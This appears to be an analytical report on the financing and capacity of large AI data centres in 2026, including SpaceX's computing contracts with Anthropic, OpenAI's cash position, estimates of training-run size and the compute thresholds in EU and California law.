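Microsoft pays for Fairwater, and Amazon for New Carlisle, out of company funds. They own the chips, so they would bear the loss if a tenant such as OpenAI or Anthropic needed less computing capacity than expected. Both could absorb a larger loss than a developer with one campus, and they have many other cloud customers who might use the machines.

Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the group would have to borrow, issue shares or use savings to keep building at the same pace. The finding applies to the five together, not necessarily to each one. Oracle's capital spending had already exceeded its operating cash flow. Amazon alone expected to spend about $200 billion in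 2026.

Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing through Project Rainier and also invests in the company, so a setback at Anthropic would cost it money in both roles. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that now convert into shares, and it has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Amazon has also arranged a credit facility that becomes available in stages as it delivers computing.

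### SpaceX builds first and finds tenants later

Most developers need a signed lease before anyone will lend them the money for a data centre. SpaceX can start building without a tenant because it borrows on the credit of the whole company and sold shares to the public in June 2026. This helps explain its speed, but it also means that SpaceX's shareholders and lenders bear the loss if tenants don't come or don't stay.

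Anthropic is by far the largest tenant. The two companies' filings show that the terms have changed several times since May. The table draws on Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) for May, on a September Reuters report relayed by IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), and on Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) for June and October.

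| Filing | Monthly fee at full capacity | Total to 2029 | Cancellation by either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 20 May 2026 | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion | 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX, 12 June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $44–46 billion | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| Anthropic draft, September 2026 | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic, 26 October 2026 | About $3.1 billion from December | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027 |

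In June the fee covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips at the two Colossus campuses, or roughly $3,850 per chip a month. In October Anthropic described two or more separate agreements. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the earliest exits would be in April and at the end of May 2027. If those dates are right, Anthropic is firmly committed to less than $19 billion from December onwards. The headline figure of $120.5 billion is based on neither side leaving before 2029.

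Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. A few days later, SpaceX used the short term to argue to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it did not have to publish the contracts. US companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX said it did not depend on these because either side could end them with 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

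That argument looks weaker now. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion. At $3.1 billion a month, three months of Anthropic's fees would equal almost two-thirds of that revenue. SpaceX's other tenants pay much less, where their terms are known. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open models, pays $150 million a month for chips at Colossus 2 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). According to IT之家, SpaceX expects $300–500 billion of revenue from AI infrastructure once 10 GW is running. If that is a yearly figure, even the lower end would require about eight contracts the size of Anthropic's.

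Anthropic has a reason to leave SpaceX, since it pays more for short-term computing than for capacity it books years ahead. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and plans to replace that computing as its own long-term capacity arrives. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, expects the SpaceX contracts to be the first that Anthropic drops. But much of the long-term capacity will not be ready by the spring of 2027, so Anthropic would find it hard to manage without SpaceX by then unless demand for Claude weakens.

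### The Fluidstack sites and Anthropic's other commitments

The finances of the $50 billion Fluidstack plan are clearest at Lake Mariner, its probable site in New York. TeraWulf's lease to Fluidstack there runs for ten years. Google promised to cover about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations if Fluidstack could not pay, and received rights to buy about 14% of TeraWulf. In October 2025 TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion against the project. Because Fluidstack is a young company, lenders were probably relying more on Google's guarantee than on Fluidstack. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google would bear the first large loss, and TeraWulf and its lenders would bear whatever the guarantee did not cover.

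The chips may have separate funding. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a special-purpose vehicle buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The chips would reportedly go to data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The Fluidstack plan's sites are in New York and Texas, but nothing confirms that the chips are for those sites. Broadcom, which helps Google develop and produce TPUs, would protect the senior lenders against a fall in the chips' resale value. Augment found no public confirmation that the deal had closed.

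The Fluidstack plan is a small part of Anthropic's spending commitments. These total about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the largest suppliers named in an October draft were Broadcom at more than $160 billion, Google's cloud at $111 billion and Amazon's at $110 billion. The Google figure has since risen to $121.3 billion.

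About $213.8 billion of this is not binding, because it depends on conditions such as a supplier's ability to find financing or falls under contracts that can still be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that rate it would take in about $67.8 billion a year, but it also has to pay staff and other costs. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on short-term computing and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

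Anthropic's November share sale raised $81 billion, more than its expected computing bill for a year. After that, it will need to grow or use the exit clauses in its contracts. Anthropic also warned investors that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing and that the capacity they have promised "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

It is unclear how likely that is. In August Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to adding computing capacity. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" lending to companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centres. Musk has an interest in that view, since SpaceX competes with such companies for tenants. But Oracle's borrowing costs suggest that lenders have become more selective since the summer.

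### Circular financing

Critics of the AI boom argue that suppliers are paying for their own sales. In the deal between SpaceX and Reflection AI, for example, Nvidia sold SpaceX the chips and also invested around $800 million in Reflection, which rents them. Nvidia's stake in SB Energy and its backstop for OpenAI, Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and Broadcom's support for the TPU loan follow the same pattern. Jurrien Timmer, an investment strategist at Fidelity, wrote in October that "the bubble might not be in valuations but in (circular) earnings", according to Prior. He meant that profits could be unreliable if the same money keeps moving among a few firms.

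The cash invested is often small compared with the contracts. Nvidia's $800 million would cover about five months of rent on Reflection's three-and-a-half-year contract. Amazon's $8 billion is about 7% of what Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic now takes in more than twice that $8 billion from its customers every quarter. For Anthropic, at least, circular money cannot explain most of the demand.

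Backstops are a greater concern because they make a project look safer at no visible cost until something goes wrong. Nvidia argues that the Ohio buildings will keep their value because OpenAI can refit them with each new generation of chips. That would help if OpenAI failed because of its own problems and another AI company wanted the space, but much less if the whole industry needed fewer data centres.

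OpenAI's ability to pay is the weakest point in Stargate's financing. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI would not explain how it calculates the figure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

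OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last about three years at the current rate, and less if the bills for new sites grow faster than revenue. Raising more money has become harder. OpenAI had collected about $11 billion by early November and has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

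OpenAI replies that it is still in the "very early stages" of turning its technology into income. It points to fast growth in advertising and cybersecurity products, and says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. But advertising brings in only about $3 billion a year, or 6% of its revenue, and the third quarter ended before revenue stopped growing.

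## What size of training run the sites allow

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Three numbers are enough to estimate the largest run that a campus could carry out:

operations in a run = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. Epoch AI puts Abilene's peak at 2.02 × 10<sup>21</sup> 8-bit operations per second. At 30% utilisation, a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

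The table repeats the calculation for Colossus 2 and Hyperion. Epoch AI gives its latest figure for Colossus 2 only in H100e, so the speed shown for Colossus 2 is based on the number of operations per H100e at Abilene.

| Campus | Peak 8-bit operations per second | Operations in 100 days at 30% | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, November 2026 | 2.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 5.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 10 times |
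| Colossus 2, late November 2026 | 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 7.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 15 times |
| Hyperion, planned for end of 2028 | 5.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 29 times |
| Hyperion, planned for end of 2029 | 1.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 54 times |

xAI's Grok 4 has the largest training run estimated so far, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 follow with about 4 and 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, according to *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's data from about June 2026. All of Abilene could repeat the Grok 4 run in less than ten days. Developers rarely disclose these numbers, and some newer models may have taken more.

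A utilisation of 30% is on the high side. Denain and Wu's Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) assumes 15 to 35% for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. That range was chosen for a chip with slower connections than the H100, so 30% is still plausible for Abilene. For reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones, the article assumes only 5 to 20%. At those rates, 100 days of reinforcement learning at Abilene would total 0.9 to 3.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The calculation also assumes 8-bit arithmetic. The chips run about half as fast in the more precise 16-bit format, which would halve every figure in the table.

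The least realistic assumption is that the whole campus works on one run. Epoch AI warns that a data centre can run many workloads in parallel or serve several users, and its definition of a data centre doesn't require the buildings to share a network. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI would have to evict Anthropic and the other tenants to use every chip itself.

### Training, experiments and inference

OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). R&D had a larger share in 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it. Inference spending that year was $1.8 billion, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

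Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of 60 to 40. These figures are uncertain because they come from press reports of the company's finances, and Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from a reported profit margin.

Developers use most of their R&D computing to test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release, rather than for the final training run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget in 2024. They found 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of computing operations than of spending, because they keep the chips busier than experiments do.

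If the 10% still held in 2025, final runs took about a twentieth of OpenAI's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100e at the end of that year. A twentieth of that capacity, running for a year at 30% utilisation, would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. This total for all of OpenAI's final runs is less than a third of what the formula gives for Abilene alone in 100 days. OpenAI could devote far more to one run, but only by taking chips from its researchers or users.

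So far, when users and training have competed for computing, companies have tended to put users first. When ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour in March 2025, OpenAI borrowed computing from its research division to cope (UncoverAlpha, *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*). Anthropic schedules training around the busiest hours of the day, a person familiar with the matter told Axios (*AI's compute wars*, 2026). Taking chips away from customers also means losing revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

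Anthropic very likely rented Colossus 1 mainly to meet demand from users. Its services had five major outages in March 2026, according to UncoverAlpha. Around that time, Anthropic began counting peak-hour use more heavily against subscribers' limits. It lifted those restrictions after the May deal, as Alderson notes, and the worst of the shortage passed. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, equal to almost a quarter of all the computing Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic uses it for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

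It is harder to tell what Anthropic does with its part of Colossus 2, where the newer chips also suit training. But in June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that user demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, still appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Why SpaceX gave up Colossus 1

SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses at once. According to people familiar with the matter, cited by Bloomberg in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), the plan failed because engineers ran into delays when they connected Colossus 1 to two other sites more than 10 miles away, and ageing network equipment made the delays worse.

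Colossus 1 also mixed chip generations. In 2025 it had about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and about 30,000 of the newer GB200s, according to OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, while the other two sites use the newer generation almost throughout. Chips training one model together have to stay synchronised, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones and the whole cluster runs at close to the slowest pace.

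Old equipment and too little bandwidth would probably have caused more trouble than the distance itself. A signal covers 10 miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while a training step can last seconds. SpaceX could have paid to fix both the equipment and the bandwidth.

Musk wrote in a post, quoted by Willison, that he was content to lease Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since technical trouble would have been a good reason to move. It also suggests that SpaceXAI had trained models at Colossus 1 until then, so the Tom's Hardware headline that the site "couldn't be used to train Grok" is an overstatement.

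Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* also gives a commercial explanation, that Grok had attracted too few users to fill the machines. Later events are consistent with this. Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing to those two companies, while Musk sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine.

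### One very large site or several linked ones

Some engineers and companies think the largest runs need their chips close together. In pre-training, each group of chips processes its own share of the data. After every step, the groups combine their corrections to the model and start the next step from the same version. This takes a lot of bandwidth. xAI's *Our gigafactory* lists 2.8 terabits per second of bandwidth for each server at Colossus 1, and a long-distance line could not provide that to thousands of servers at once.

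Microsoft's design for Fairwater reflects the same concern. The chips sit on two floors, with cables through the ceiling between them, so that more chips are within reach of the fastest connections. Lockwood calculates from the published details that the network could join up to 131,072 chips at full speed. The first Wisconsin building probably holds more than that, about 175,000 if its H100e figure is right. Either some of those chips share bandwidth or the network differs from Lockwood's reconstruction. So a campus's total can overstate how many chips work well as a single cluster, even when they are all in one building.

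The opposing view is that, with good connections between sites, total capacity matters more than the size of any one campus. The best evidence is Google, which trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across several data centres in 2023. OODA Loop called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster, but described Google as the "master of multi-datacenter-training". Google has one group of campuses around Omaha and another around Columbus, and Data Center Richness describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry.

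Microsoft is attempting this over a much longer distance. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are more than 1,000 km apart, so a signal takes at least 5 milliseconds each way. That delay is short compared with a training step of several seconds, and bandwidth is the tighter limit. If the link works well enough for a joint run, the two sites together offer about 1.2 million H100e, more than Abilene but less than Colossus 2.

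Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for linked sites. Denain and Wu point out that most of the work is generating attempts at a task, which is a form of inference. Separate copies of the model can do this in different places. The sites only need to send back the attempts and their scores, and receive an updated model from time to time. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte in 8-bit form, which a one-terabit-per-second line can carry in eight seconds. Pre-training would have to move a comparable amount of data between sites after every step.

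Inference is even easier to spread out, because each user's request can go to whichever chips are free. Anthropic has built software that distributes its workloads across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different suppliers, according to Forlini.

Linking sites can fail when the equipment is old and the chips differ, as the trouble at Colossus 1 shows, but Google's experience shows that it can work. A very large campus is most useful for pre-training, particularly for a developer without Google's networks. Most of a developer's computing goes to other work, for which total computing capacity across all sites is the better measure.

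### The seven-month doubling and the 2025 projection

Epoch AI found in a mid-2026 data series that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has slightly more than tripled each year. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024. New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have held the record since then, but Abilene never has. The latest estimate for Colossus 2, 1.475 million H100e, is very close to the trend.

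In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100e by November 2027 if runs kept growing at the same rate. Fairwater Wisconsin was due to have twice that many by then, but it has been delayed, and none of the six projects is now due to have 2.5 million H100e on a single campus by that date. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million, and Hyperion is not expected to pass 2.5 million until the end of 2028.

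QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa is the only site in Epoch AI's series that could still be large enough in time, with 3.5 million H100e in mid-November 2027. The series lists no user for it. If it were delayed by a few months, which has been common, no single site would be large enough in time.

Linked sites might be large enough for a training run that no single site could support. Fairwater Atlanta and the first two Wisconsin buildings should together have the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips by November 2027, and Microsoft's new campus next to Stargate's in Abilene could add 1.5 million that month. For such a run, Microsoft would have to connect all three sites and use most of their chips.

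Known training runs have also stopped keeping pace with the data centres. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and about a year later *Power & grid demand* still listed no larger run. Secrecy and the growing demand for inference may each explain part of this. A run of 2.5 million H100e by late 2027 is possible, but it looks less likely than when Epoch AI projected it.

### Laws that use compute thresholds

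Some laws use the number of operations in a training run to decide which AI models need closer oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10<sup>26</sup>. At 30% utilisation, all of Abilene would pass the European threshold in about 5 hours and the Californian one in about 2 days. Colossus 2 would pass them in about 3 hours and 32 hours, respectively.

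A developer can cross either threshold without a giant campus. In 100 days, about 2,000 H100e can perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and about 20,000 can perform 10<sup>26</sup>. Those 20,000 H100e are 2% of Abilene's computing capacity. Regulators therefore can't tell from the size of a data centre whether a model trained there falls under these laws, and if they watched only the largest sites, they would miss many places where such a run could happen.

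However, of the 3,545 models behind the list in *Power & grid demand*, only Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 have published estimates above the higher line of 10<sup>26</sup>. The real number is probably higher, since the estimates leave out much of what developers keep secret.

The size of a training run also depends on what counts as training. Denain and Wu note that discussions of compute thresholds often refer only to the final run. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the same model, but the experiments before the final run can take several times as much computing as the run itself.

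A larger run does not always produce a better model. GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 and was more capable, but its training run was an estimated one-sixth the size. That run used roughly 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.
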